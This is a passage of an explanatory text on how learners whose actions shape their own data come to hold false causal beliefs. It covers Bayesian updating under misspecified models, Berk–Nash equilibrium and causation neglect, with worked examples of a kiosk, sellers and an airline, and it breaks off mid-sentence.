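# How learners that generate their own data come to believe false causes

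## Learners whose actions shape their data

A learner that acts on its beliefs produces some of the data it later learns from. A shop's sales records depend on when the shop was open, and a doctor's case notes depend on which treatments the doctor chose. Anyone who learns from such records can end up with a false explanation, meaning a causal belief that predicts well as long as the learner keeps behaving as it does now, but is wrong about what would happen if it behaved differently. Economists have studied this problem mostly in people and firms, and computer scientists mostly in programs that learn by trial and error.

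A weather forecaster may be badly wrong about why it rains, but her forecasts do not affect the weather. If she forecasts a dry Tuesday and it rains, the rain counts against her theory. Some other forecasts can change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority changes the activity it is about. Machine learning long treated prediction as if it were weather forecasting. Its standard theory, as the paper points out, assumes that a model's predictions cannot affect the source of the data.

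Now take a shopkeeper who believes that nobody in his street shops on Mondays. He closes on Mondays, his till records no Monday sales, and the ledger fits his belief every week. Every figure in the ledger is correct. It just holds nothing about the Mondays on which he might have opened, and ten more years of bookkeeping at the same hours will not change that. (A shopkeeper who remembers that he was closed will draw no conclusion from the empty column. A program that receives only dates and sales may well draw one.)

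This resembles a self-fulfilling prophecy, the sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 term for a false belief that makes itself true. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds a condition that Merton had left implicit, which is that the people involved must misread the causal order. For example, a teacher expects a pupil to excel, teaches that pupil better, sees high marks, and concludes that the expectation merely followed the pupil's talent. Biggs thinks this mistake is reasonable, since talented pupils do exist and teachers often spot them. If the teacher had believed something else, the marks would have been different in the self-fulfilling case, but not in the case where the teacher had only spotted talent. The shopkeeper's case differs in that his belief may change only what he sees of the street, while the teacher's belief changes the pupil.

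### Policies, confounders and exploration

Here, a *learner* is any system that updates a model from data and acts on that model. The shopkeeper is one, and so is a program that picks an advertisement for a web page and counts the clicks. A learner's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, such as "close on Mondays, open on other days". Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this cycle for programs that learn by acting and collecting rewards. The program uses its policy to pick an action, receives an observation from the environment, updates its internal state, and then picks again.

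*Self-generated data* are observations whose distribution depends on the learner's own actions. For example, the advertising program's log holds no clicks on advertisements the program never showed. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an acting program influences its future data, and the distribution of those data shifts whenever its policy changes. It lists this as one difference between learning by acting and supervised learning, where the learner receives examples with the right answers attached. The learner may overlook the dependence. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) formally models a doctor who estimates causal effects from a dataset without taking into account that the doctor's own choices produced it.

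A *confounder* is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate without either causing the other. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) mentions a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with holiday sales that might have come anyway. Christmas increases both the advertising and the sales. The firm's own policy helps create this confounding, because Christmas affects the advertising only through the firm's decision to advertise then.

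*Exploration* means taking actions that currently look worse in order to learn their effects. For the shopkeeper, it would mean opening on a few Mondays. A common method, called ε-greedy, takes the action that currently looks best with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it takes the worse-looking action 5 per cent of the time, so the shopkeeper would open on two or three Mondays a year. One weakness, described in Murphy's overview, is that the method keeps trying every action at a constant rate forever, however clear the answer has become, unless the designer lets $\varepsilon$ shrink towards zero.

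### Observing a value and setting it

Exploration helps because picking an action at random removes the information that the action would otherwise carry about the reason for picking it. Statisticians write $P(Y \mid X=x)$ for the probability of $Y$ among cases where $X$ equals $x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ for the probability of $Y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$ from outside. Ambuehl and colleagues explain that the *do* operator cuts a variable off from its usual causes and replaces it with a constant, while the variables it affects still respond to it as before.

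A case with two boxes shows how far the two probabilities can come apart. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, imagine that one box contains a prize and the other a frog, each arrangement being equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box. An onlooker who sees the expert open box 1 can therefore be certain that a prize will come out: the conditional probability is 1. Suppose instead that someone who knows nothing opens box 1. The probability of a prize is now 1/2. If $\theta$ stands for the location of the prize and $a$ for the box that the person opens, the two calculations are

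$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1,$$

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

The only change is from $P(\theta \mid a)$ to $P(\theta)$. The expert's choice is evidence about the prize's location because the location caused that choice, which isn't true of a choice made in ignorance. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a system which chooses its own actions should treat them as interventions and treat only what it observes from outside as evidence. They also warn that nobody can work out the effect of an intervention without knowing what causes what. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, $do(a)$ would also make the prize's location certain.

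In practice, setting a variable usually requires some kind of lottery. Men who join the army differ in background from men who do not, so comparing their later lives mixes the effect of service with the effect of background. The American draft selected men to serve by lottery, and in 1990 the economist Joshua Angrist used that lottery to estimate the effect of service itself.

People seem to grasp the distinction between observing an action and intervening on it fairly well. Ambuehl and colleagues review an experiment by York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman, who described to participants either a chain, in which an action causes some intermediate condition, or a fork, in which the condition causes the action. When participants only observed the action, they judged the condition equally likely under both descriptions. When someone chose or forced the action, they correctly judged the condition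 more likely under the chain than under the fork. So a person can hold a false causal belief without being confused about what causation is.

Different causal structures can imply exactly the same observations. Suppose the shopkeeper's records show that long opening hours and high sales go together. Long hours might bring in customers, or he might stay open late when the shop is already full. With suitable parameters, either account fits the joint frequencies perfectly, so more records of this kind cannot show which is right. The accounts differ only in what they predict would happen if he set his hours by tossing a coin. Ambuehl and colleagues make the general point that a wrong causal structure with the same observable implications as the right one predicts just as well until somebody uses it to choose an action.

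### How a false hypothesis gains weight

The usual account of how data make a learner "surer" is *Bayesian updating*. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a weight on each. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Hypotheses under which the observation was more probable gain weight relative to the others.

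How fast a hypothesis loses ground depends on its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth, which measures how badly it fits the data:

$$KL(Q \,\|\, Q_\theta) = E_Q\!\left[\log \frac{q(Y)}{q_\theta(Y)}\right].$$

Here $q(Y)$ is the true probability of outcome $Y$, and $q_\theta(Y)$ is its probability under hypothesis $\theta$. The formula averages the logarithm of $q(Y)/q_\theta(Y)$ over outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. The result is zero when the hypothesis matches the truth, and it grows as the hypothesis assigns too little probability to outcomes that occur often.

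If the true hypothesis is in the set, the weight ends up on it under fairly mild conditions. A *misspecified model* is a set of hypotheses that does not contain the true one, so the weight has to go to false hypotheses. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin and a learner who considers only four probabilities of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the learner starts with equal weights and sees 50 heads in 100 flips.

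| Hypothesis (probability of heads) | Divergence from the fair coin | Odds in favour of 0.6 over it after 100 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 | about 230,000 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | about 790 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | – |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | about 2 × 10²¹ to 1 |

The learner now puts nearly 99.9 per cent of its weight on a false hypothesis. After 1,000 flips with the same share of heads, the odds over the nearest rival would be about 10²⁹ to 1. Each flip is valid evidence, and the learner makes no arithmetical error. It becomes surer that 0.6 is the best of the four hypotheses, but it has no way to express that all four are wrong. Anyone who compared the predicted 60 heads with the actual 50 would soon grow suspicious, but Esponda and Pouzo say that models of this type rule out such suspicion by assumption. That is a limitation when the learner is a person who can check predictions against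 results.

False certainty can also be unstable. Suppose a learner observing a fair coin considers only two values for the chance of heads, 0.25 and 0.75, which fit the coin equally badly. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75 and each tail cuts them to a third, so the odds rise and fall at random, and the learner swings forever between near-certainty of one value and near-certainty of the other.

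The coin falls the same way whatever the learner believes. But when the data are self-generated, a hypothesis can fit well under one action and badly under another. The relevant measure is its average misfit across actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one. An action the learner never takes has zero weight, so being wrong about that action doesn't increase a hypothesis's average misfit.

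Esponda and Pouzo work through a seller who can charge either 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The seller assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but the steepest line he considers loses 3.5 sales per unit of price, and the true line loses 4. While he charges 2, the line that best fits his records predicts 10 sales at the high price, for revenue of 100, so he raises the price. While he charges 10, every line that fits his records predicts more than 26 sales at the low price, for revenue above 50, so he cuts it again. He never settles on a price because neither one is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, an action that is best given the beliefs that best fit the data it produces. Each time he acts on a false belief, he produces data that count against it, whereas the shopkeeper who stays closed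 on Mondays cuts off the only data that could correct his belief.

### When more data make the error worse

Self-generated data can therefore weaken a false belief or make the learner surer of it. Esponda and Pouzo distinguish two obstacles to correcting such a belief. First, a learner may have the true hypothesis among those it considers and still hold a self-confirming belief, one that agrees with everything it observes while acting on it, because it never takes the actions that would expose the error. Exploration is the natural remedy. Second, a learner with a misspecified model can be wrong even about the actions it takes every day, and exploration gives it more observations to fit with hypotheses that are all false. The shopkeeper who opens on a few Mondays will learn how Mondays sell only if his model lets sales depend on whether he was open.

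The answer matters in practice to AI developers. The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect data from agents' own interactions with their environments to far outgrow data from humans and become the main source of improvement in AI, according to VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language-model agents that already learn, through acting, to call a tool such as a search engine in response to cues unrelated to whether the task needs it.

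## How time of day comes to look like a cause

The shopkeeper who closes on Mondays started out with his false belief, but a learner can also acquire one from its own experience. The following example is made up, with numbers small enough to check by hand. A learner starts with the same opinion of mornings and evenings, has some bad luck, and ends up with a false belief about evenings that its records keep supporting.

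### A kiosk with two shifts

The learner runs a kiosk with a morning and an evening shift. In either shift, at most one customer comes, with probability 0.8 if the kiosk is open and 0.2 if it is closed. A customer is less likely to come when it is closed because most people can see from down the street whether the shutters are up. A camera counts arrivals whether the kiosk is open or closed. Opening costs 1, a served customer brings in 2, and staying closed earns 0. Opening therefore earns $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$ on average in either shift, so the best policy is to open for both.

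The learner's model has one arrival probability for mornings and another for evenings, but it doesn't include whether the kiosk was open. If the learner's estimate for a shift is $\theta$, it values opening at $2\theta - 1$, so it opens when $\theta$ exceeds one half. For each time of day, it starts with four imaginary shifts, three of which had a customer. Its estimate is the share of shifts at that time of day with a customer, including the imaginary ones. This is ordinary Bayesian updating with a mildly optimistic prior.

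| Evening | Kiosk | Customer | Estimate for evenings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 1 | open | no | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 2 | open | yes | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 3 | open | no | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| 4 | open | no | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| 5 to 104 | closed | 20 in 100 evenings | 24/108 = 0.22 |

Three of the first four evenings happen to be empty. The estimate no longer exceeds one half, so the learner closes in the evening. Because the kiosk is closed, a customer comes only one evening in five, and the estimate falls towards 0.2 and stays there. The learner then values opening in the evening at $2 \times 0.2 - 1 = -0.6$, when the true value is +0.6. Mornings go normally and their estimate settles near 0.8, so by the camera's count they are four times as busy as evenings.

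This takes only a little bad luck. The estimate exceeds one half exactly when shifts with a customer outnumber empty ones, and they start two ahead. While the kiosk is open, this lead grows by one with probability 0.8 and shrinks by one with probability 0.2. By the standard random-walk formula, the chance that the lead ever falls to zero is $(0.2/0.8)^2 = 1/16$. A closed kiosk reopens if enough people turn up at the shutters, which happens with probability $0.2/0.8 = 1/4$, and a reopened kiosk closes again with probability $1/4$. If $c$ is the chance that a kiosk that has just closed for a shift ends up closed for good, then $c = \tfrac34 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14\, c$, which gives $c = \tfrac45$. The learner therefore shuts any given shift permanently with probability $\tfrac1{16} \times \tfrac45 = \tfrac1{20}$.

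### Four steady states

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, define a steady state as a belief and an action such that the action is the best one given the belief, and what the learner then observes leaves the belief unchanged. A learner that is certain the evening arrival rate is 0.2 will stay closed in the evening, and one that is certain the rate is 0.8 will open. No single evening's count will change either belief. Each of the two shifts can settle into either state, so the kiosk has four steady states. The last column of the table applies the 1-in-20 chance to 400 identical kiosks.

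| Kiosk opens | Believed arrival rate, morning | Believed arrival rate, evening | Average profit per day | Kiosks out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shifts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 361 |
| Morning only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 19 |
| Evening only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 19 |
| Never | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

Time of day looks like a cause only in the two lopsided states, where a learner opens for just one shift. The 19 learners that open only in the evening are as sure of their customers' habits as the 19 that open only in the morning. A learner that opens for both shifts takes the best action based on a false model, since it thinks just as many people would come if it closed. This mistake doesn't reduce its earnings as long as a closed kiosk earns nothing. A learner that never opens thinks the street is quiet at all hours.

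*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) gives an example similar to the kiosk, in which a seller ignores a real effect of its own action. The paper calls this *causation neglect*. The seller produces 1 or 2 units and does not realise that a competitor sees this amount before choosing to produce 1 or 2 units itself. The competitor produces 2 units with probability 2/3 if the seller produces 1, and with probability 1/3 if the seller produces 2. The seller earns $a(4.5 - a - y)$, where $a$ is its own output and $y$ is the competitor's.

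A seller who always produces 1 earns about 1.83 on average. He believes the competitor's output would stay the same if he switched to 2, so he expects to earn only 1.67 from switching and keeps producing 1. Switching would in fact earn him 2.33. Always producing 2 is also a steady state, and Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the seller can end up in either one from any initial belief that leaves every rate of high output possible.

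### A correct prediction and a false counterfactual

The learner that closes the kiosk in the evenings correctly predicts the camera's count for tomorrow evening. A street cleaner who wants to know when the pavement will be empty can rely on this estimate, but someone thinking of buying the kiosk and opening it in the evening can't, because the estimate is for evenings when the kiosk is closed.

Time of day does influence arrivals through the learner's own policy, which uses the clock to decide when to open. If someone set the learner's clock twelve hours wrong, the learner would close during the real morning and open during the real evening, and most of the customers would move to the evening too.

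*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines two terms that help describe the learner's mistake. The *total effect* of one variable on another is how much the second changes when someone sets the first from outside and lets everything in between respond. The *controlled direct effect* is how much it changes when someone also holds the variables in between at fixed values. Pearl's example is a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug's total effect is how much good it does under patients' present habits. Someone deciding whether patients should take aspirin during the treatment needs to know the drug's controlled direct effects, with aspirin and without it.

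At the kiosk, time of day takes the place of the drug and opening takes the place of the aspirin. With the present policy left to respond, moving from morning to evening changes the arrival rate by $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. With the kiosk held open, the change is $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$, and with the kiosk held closed it is $0.2 - 0.2 = 0$. So the total effect is large and the controlled direct effect is zero. The learner has measured the total effect correctly and uses it as if it were the direct one. In symbols,

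$$P(\text{customer} \mid \text{evening}) = 0.2, \qquad P(\text{customer} \mid \text{evening},\, do(\text{open})) = 0.8.$$

The learner needs the number on the right to decide whether to open, but it uses the one on the left. It wrongly believes that the evenings would stay empty if the kiosk opened, and no observation contradicts this belief because the kiosk never opens in the evening.

### The argument, premise by premise

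The kiosk is one instance of a general argument, which runs as follows.

- Outcomes depend on the learner's action.
- The learner's policy ties the action to some feature of the situation.
- The model omits the action, or else the action never varies within a value of the feature.
- So the data the learner collects fit the hypothesis that the feature is the cause.

If outcomes did not depend on the action, the kiosk's learner would be like a weather forecaster, whose forecasts don't change the weather. If the evening arrival rate were 0.2 whether or not the kiosk opened, the learner's belief would be true and closing would be the right decision. If the rate were 0.8 at all times, open or closed, three empty evenings out of four could still lead the learner to close the kiosk. But bad luck alone would not sustain the false belief, because customers would keep arriving while the kiosk was closed.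 With probability 0.8, one would come the next evening and push the estimate back above one half.

The effect of the action also has to be large enough to change the decision. If a closed kiosk attracted customers with probability 0.6, closing would still put people off, but the learner's estimate would climb back towards 0.6 and the learner would reopen the kiosk. The false belief about evenings can last only because the probability of an arrival is above one half when the kiosk is open and below one half when it is closed.

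Suppose instead that the learner chooses its action by tossing a coin before each shift, so the action does not depend on the time of day. The camera then counts a customer in half of all mornings and half of all evenings, since $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, and time of day no longer looks like a cause. But the learner knows no more than before about its own influence, because 0.5 is the rate for neither an open kiosk nor a closed one.

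In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call correlations that a policy creates in this way *policy confounding*. Their formal test uses the features a program relies on to make two predictions, one for only the situations the policy produces and one for every situation with those features, including those the policy never reaches. If the predictions differ, the policy has confounded the features. In the kiosk example, "evening" predicts an arrival rate of 0.2 among the evenings the learner produces, but either 0.2 or 0.8 when the open evenings are included.

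The correlation between action and feature does not always last. Spiegler (2023), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, shows that people who act on a causal mistake can destroy the correlation that misled them. The people in his model decide whether to take a costly action that has no effect. Suppose the action is taking a vitamin pill, and health depends only on the season. If some people took the pill only in summer, when health is better, pill-taking would correlate with good health, and anyone who ignored the season would credit the pill. But only people who keep track of the season can time their pills by it. When those people compare pill-takers with others in the same season, they find that the pill does nothing and stop buying it, so nobody's pill-taking varies with the season any more and the correlation disappears.

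Spiegler's result holds if, roughly, some people simply track more variables than others. If different people track different variables, the losses can be as large as they would be without this correction. The mechanism doesn't help the kiosk's learner, which tracks the counterpart of the season and leaves out the counterpart of the pill. The learner ties opening to the time of day by acting on its mistake.

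Now suppose that the learner's model does include the action, and that the kiosk has been both open and closed many times in each shift. The learner then finds a rate of 0.8 when the kiosk is open and 0.2 when it is closed, in both the morning and the evening. Time of day makes no difference once the learner knows whether the kiosk was open, and the learner opens for both shifts.

The argument is still incomplete, because an action chosen because of a belief must also produce data that agree with the belief. This did not happen to the seller who kept switching between two prices. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) describe a learner that thinks its action has no effect on an outcome, although the outcome has probability 3/4 under one action and 1/4 under the other. Given its payoffs, the learner prefers the first action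 when it thinks the outcome is unlikely, but that action makes the outcome likely. Like the seller, the learner never settles on one action, though the share of the time it chooses each one approaches one half.

The kiosk would behave like this if people came with probability 0.2 when it was open and 0.8 when it was closed. While the kiosk was open, the estimate would fall until the learner closed it, and while it was closed, the estimate would rise until the learner opened it again. In both shifts, the estimate would end up near one half and the kiosk would be open about half the time. The learner would still lose money by ignoring its own influence, but it would have no reason to think mornings differ from evenings.

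A belief can also fail the first time the learner acts on it. Halpern and colleagues retell the story of a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, expecting fewer snakes. Local people began to breed cobras for the money, many escaped, and the snake population grew. The governor's theory was false, and acting on it exposed the error. The kiosk's learner also has a false theory, but acts on it by keeping the kiosk closed. The theory predicts well when the kiosk is closed, so acting on it doesn't expose the error.

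### An omitted action and an unvaried one

The learner may leave its action out of the model, or it may record the action but never vary it. Either fault can produce the same false belief from the same history, but new evidence affects that belief differently depending on the fault.

Airlines provide a practical case of an omitted action. They reserve some seats on each flight for passengers who will pay the full fare, and use past full-fare sales to decide how many. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) studies an airline whose demand model leaves out the fact that some passengers would pay the full fare but buy a cheap ticket if they can get one. When the airline offers more cheap seats, it sells fewer full-fare tickets. It takes this as a sign of weak demand, reserves fewer seats on the next flight, and again sells fewer full-fare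 tickets.

In their simulated example, the plane has 100 seats, a cheap ticket costs 70 per cent of the full fare, and the best number of seats to hold back is 95. An airline that stuck with its initial, mistaken model would hold back 70. If it instead starts at 100 and updates its estimate after every flight, it ends up at the worst possible number in all ten simulated runs. The example is stylised, but Kleywegt and colleagues note that some practitioners already knew of the effect. Unlike the kiosk, the airline can go wrong without an unlucky start, because it would not keep holding back a sensible number of seats even if it began there. Its forecasting model left out the number of seats held back, although the airline had set that number itself for every flight.

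Recording the action is not enough if the policy always pairs it with the same feature. Suppose that the kiosk has opened every morning and closed every evening, and that the log says so. Two quite different accounts of the street then fit the log equally well:

| Situation | In the log? | Arrival rate if only opening matters | Arrival rate if only time of day matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, open | yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
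| Evening, closed | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Morning, closed | no | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Evening, open | no | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In *Exploration Scavenging*, Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008) used this pattern to prove that a company cannot always work out how well a new policy for placing advertisements would do from the log of its present policy. They constructed two worlds, each with two kinds of web page and two actions. In both worlds, the present policy always takes one action on one kind of page and the other action on the other kind. The logs from the two worlds are identical, yet a new policy that swaps the actions would earn the highest possible reward in one world and nothing in the other. The present policy takes each action half the time, so the company could not detect the problem by counting how often it has tried each action.

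Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe whose members perform a ritual before dawn every day because they are certain that the sun would not rise otherwise. This is an extreme case of an action that never varies. The tribe's model includes the ritual, and their mistake is the opposite of the kiosk's, since they credit their action with an effect it lacks. But the sunrise that follows the ritual is equally probable under the true account and under theirs, and because they are certain, they see nothing to gain from skipping a day.

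To see the difference between the two faults, consider a second learner that goes through the same four opening evenings at the kiosk but also records whether the kiosk was open. Like the original learner, it starts from three imaginary customers in four open evenings and closes when its estimate reaches 4/8. Its estimate for *open* evenings then stays at 0.50, because closed evenings don't count towards it. After another hundred evenings, it is exactly as unsure about opening as it was on the fourth, while the original learner has become steadily surer of a figure near 0.2. Suppose a relative with a key then opens the kiosk one evening and a customer comes. The second learner's estimate rises to 5/9, which is enough for it to reopen. The original learner's estimate only moves from 0.222 to 0.229, because it counts that evening like any other.

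If the second learner considers only the next shift's profit, it closes its evenings for good with probability 1/16 even with the extra column. This is slightly more than the original learner's 1/20, because lucky arrivals at closed shutters can no longer lead it to reopen. The column does give a more patient learner a reason to try opening again. At an estimate of 0.50, opening breaks even on average and might reveal that evenings are profitable, though a longer run of bad luck could still make even a patient learner close for good. The original learner has no such reason however patient it is, because it believes it learns just as much about evening demand from the camera when the kiosk is closed.

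## Learners that believe their actions make no difference

The kiosk's learner and the seller who overlooks his competitor's response both show causation neglect. Formally, this means that each hypothesis $\theta$ the learner considers gives outcomes the same probabilities under every action,

$$Q_\theta(y \mid a) = Q_\theta(y \mid a') \quad \text{for all actions } a, a',$$

although the true probabilities $Q(y \mid a)$ do depend on the action. The true hypothesis is then missing from the set, so the learner will end up believing something false. What it ends up believing depends on what it does, and economists have worked out a good deal about which combinations of belief and action can last.

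### Where beliefs settle when the truth is missing

In 1966, Robert Berk proved a result for the simpler case in which the learner does not influence its data. A Bayesian learner's weight ends up on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo give a version of the theorem that includes a rate. If every hypothesis in a group has a divergence at least $\rho$ above the minimum, the group's total weight after $t$ observations shrinks roughly like $e^{-\rho t}$. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the average log-likelihood ratio per observation approaches the difference in divergence. In the fair-coin example, a gap of 0.067 per flip was enough for near-certainty after 100 flips.

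Berk's theorem does not determine which hypothesis a learner comes to believe when several fit equally well. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, takes up this question for learners that consider a continuum of hypotheses. One of his examples is a worker with a stalled career. Her results fit perfectly if she has no ability, whatever her circumstances, or if she has ability but her circumstances cancel it out exactly. Jin proves that she comes to blame a lack of ability, whichever explanation she favoured at first, as long as her initial belief spreads smoothly over all the possibilities.

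Each hypothesis can be plotted as a point, with ability on one axis and circumstances on the other. After $t$ observations, the hypotheses that still fit tolerably lie within about $1/\sqrt{t}$ of a perfect fit. "No ability" is a whole line of points, so the hypotheses around it form a strip whose area shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$. The exact cancellation is a single point, so the hypotheses around it form a disc whose area shrinks like $1/t$. The odds in favour of "no ability" therefore grow like $\sqrt{t}$, although neither explanation ever predicts better. Bayesian updating favours the explanation that needs fewer coincidences, and that explanation may well be wrong.

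### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Berk's theorem assumes that the data come from a fixed source, so it does not directly cover self-generated data. Esponda and Pouzo's concept of Berk–Nash equilibrium picks out the cases where belief and action hold each other in place. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the share of the time that the learner takes action $a$. These shares are a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that meets two conditions:

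1. Every action the learner takes is best for it, given the belief.
2. The belief gives weight only to hypotheses that minimise the average misfit $\sum_a \sigma(a)\, KL\big(Q(\cdot \mid a) \,\|\, Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\big)$.

In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the learner's belief only has to be the best available, judged by the data that its own behaviour produces, whereas an ordinary Nash equilibrium requires the belief to be correct. Esponda and Pouzo show that if a learner settles on a single action, that action must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Once the learner takes only one action, its data come from a fixed source, so Berk's theorem applies again.

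The two-seller game from Fudenberg and colleagues illustrates the conditions. The seller assumes that his competitor produces high output with a fixed probability $p$, whatever he himself produces. He expects a payoff of $2.5 - p$ from producing 1 unit and $3 - 2p$ from producing 2, so he prefers to produce 2 when $p$ is below one half and 1 when it is above. But the competitor responds to the seller's output, so the $p$ that best fits the seller's records depends on how much he produces.

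| Seller always produces | Best-fitting $p$ | Expects from 1 unit | Expects from 2 units | Would really earn from 1 | Would really earn from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2/3 | 1.83 | 1.67 | 1.83 | 2.33 |
| 2 units | 1/3 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 1.83 | 2.33 |

Both rows meet both conditions. In the first row, the seller gives up half a unit of profit each time, more than a fifth of what he could earn. In the second row, he makes the right choice but falsely believes that cutting his output would cost him 0.17, when it would cost 0.50.

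Sometimes every equilibrium is suboptimal. Esponda and Pouzo describe a buyer who offers a price and gets the object if its seller values it at less than that. The buyer correctly judges how his price affects the chance of a deal, but he overlooks that a higher price also attracts better objects. Suppose he buys used bicycles, sellers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, and each bicycle is worth 300 more to him than to its seller. His best offer is 300, which gets him bicycles worth 450 to him on average. If he assumes that bicycles would average 450 at any price, his best offer appears to be 225. The bicycles he gets at 225 are worth only 412.5 on average, so he cuts his offer to about 206. His offers eventually settle at 200, for bicycles worth 400 on average. His estimate then matches the value of the bicycles he gets, but his average profit per offer is 40, compared with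 45 if he had kept offering 300.

A learner can also get stuck this way merely by underestimating its influence. In another example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a worker chooses effort 0, 1 or 2, which gives a 1/12, 1/2 or 9/10 chance of success. His payoff is the effort level if he succeeds and zero if he fails, minus half the effort level in either case. He knows that effort helps, but thinks that full effort adds only 1/3 to the chance of success and that the rest depends on his skill. If he makes no effort and succeeds one time in twelve, he concludes that he has the lowest skill he considers possible. He then expects full effort to succeed 5 times in 12 and lose him 1/6 on average, when it would actually gain him 0.8.

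### Reaching a false belief from any starting point

Fudenberg and colleagues' Theorem 4 shows that learners can reach an equilibrium in many cases of causation neglect. If the learner thinks its action has no effect on outcomes, and an action is a *uniformly strict* Berk–Nash equilibrium, there is a positive probability that the learner ends up taking that action forever. This holds for any initial belief that leaves the same hypotheses possible.

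"Strict" means the action is the only best one given some belief that satisfies the second condition. "Uniformly" means it is the only best one given every such belief. The difference matters when two hypotheses fit the data equally well. Fudenberg and colleagues imagine a monopolist who can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, and whose customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7. He considers only two hypotheses, an even spread from 0 to 8 and an even spread from 2 to 10. When he charges 5, half the customers buy. The first hypothesis predicts 3/8 and the second 5/8, so they fit equally badly. His best price is 5 if he believes the higher range but 4 if he believes the lower one, so charging 5 is strict but not uniformly strict.

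While he charges 5, his belief drifts at random between the two hypotheses. Eventually he sees a run of customers who don't buy, becomes nearly certain of the lower range and cuts his price to 4. At that price three in four customers buy, exactly as the higher range predicts, so he goes back to 5. He never settles on 5, even though charging it is his only Berk–Nash equilibrium and a strict one.

In the proof of Theorem 4, a learner that thinks its action is irrelevant keeps only a tally of outcomes, so its belief doesn't depend on which actions produced them. The theorem assumes that any outcome possible under one action is possible under all of them. So whatever the learner is doing now, it has some chance of seeing a long run of outcomes that looks just like what the equilibrium action would have produced, and a long enough run outweighs any initial belief.

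The learner now puts almost all its weight on the hypotheses that best fit the outcomes of the equilibrium action. Because the equilibrium is uniformly strict, the learner switches to that action however its weight is divided among those hypotheses. The action itself then produces outcomes that, on average, increase the weight on the same hypotheses. Fudenberg and colleagues use a result about random processes to show that, with probability at least one half, the learner's belief never shifts enough to change its action again.

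The theorem guarantees only a positive probability that the seller in the two-seller game ends up with the worse action, and that probability can be tiny. Suppose he starts with imaginary observations of the competitor in which low output leads high output by ten. He produces 2 units, so the lead grows by one with probability 2/3 and shrinks by one with probability 1/3. The chance that it ever disappears is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024.

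The theorem applies to evenings at the kiosk if they are treated as a separate learning problem, which is allowed because the learner estimates the arrival rates for mornings and evenings separately. If the kiosk stays closed, a single arrival rate fits best, and at that rate closing is the only best action. Likewise, opening is the only best action at the higher rate that fits best when the kiosk stays open. Both actions are therefore uniformly strict equilibria, and a learner that rules out no arrival rate can end up with either one, however optimistic it is at first. The 1-in-20 chance of closing for good applies to one particular initial belief.

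The theorem depends on causation neglect, as another of Fudenberg and colleagues' examples shows. A central bank must choose between letting its currency float and pegging it to the dollar. Pegging is actually better, with an average payoff of 1.15 against 0.5, and it is a uniformly strict equilibrium. But the bank knows that speculators attack only pegged currencies, and it may start out nearly certain that they would attack. In that case it floats forever, because it can't learn about attacks on a pegged currency while its own is floating. A learner with causation neglect can't get stuck through its initial belief alone, since it thinks everything it sees is relevant to every action. There is always some chance that it will switch to the right action, or away from it.

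### Beliefs that cycle

The seller who can charge 2 or 10 has no equilibrium with a single price, because his records at each price recommend the other one. But the share of the time that he charges each price does settle down. Esponda and Pouzo show that if he charges 10 in a small share $\sigma$ of periods, the demand line that best fits his records starts at 40 sales and falls by

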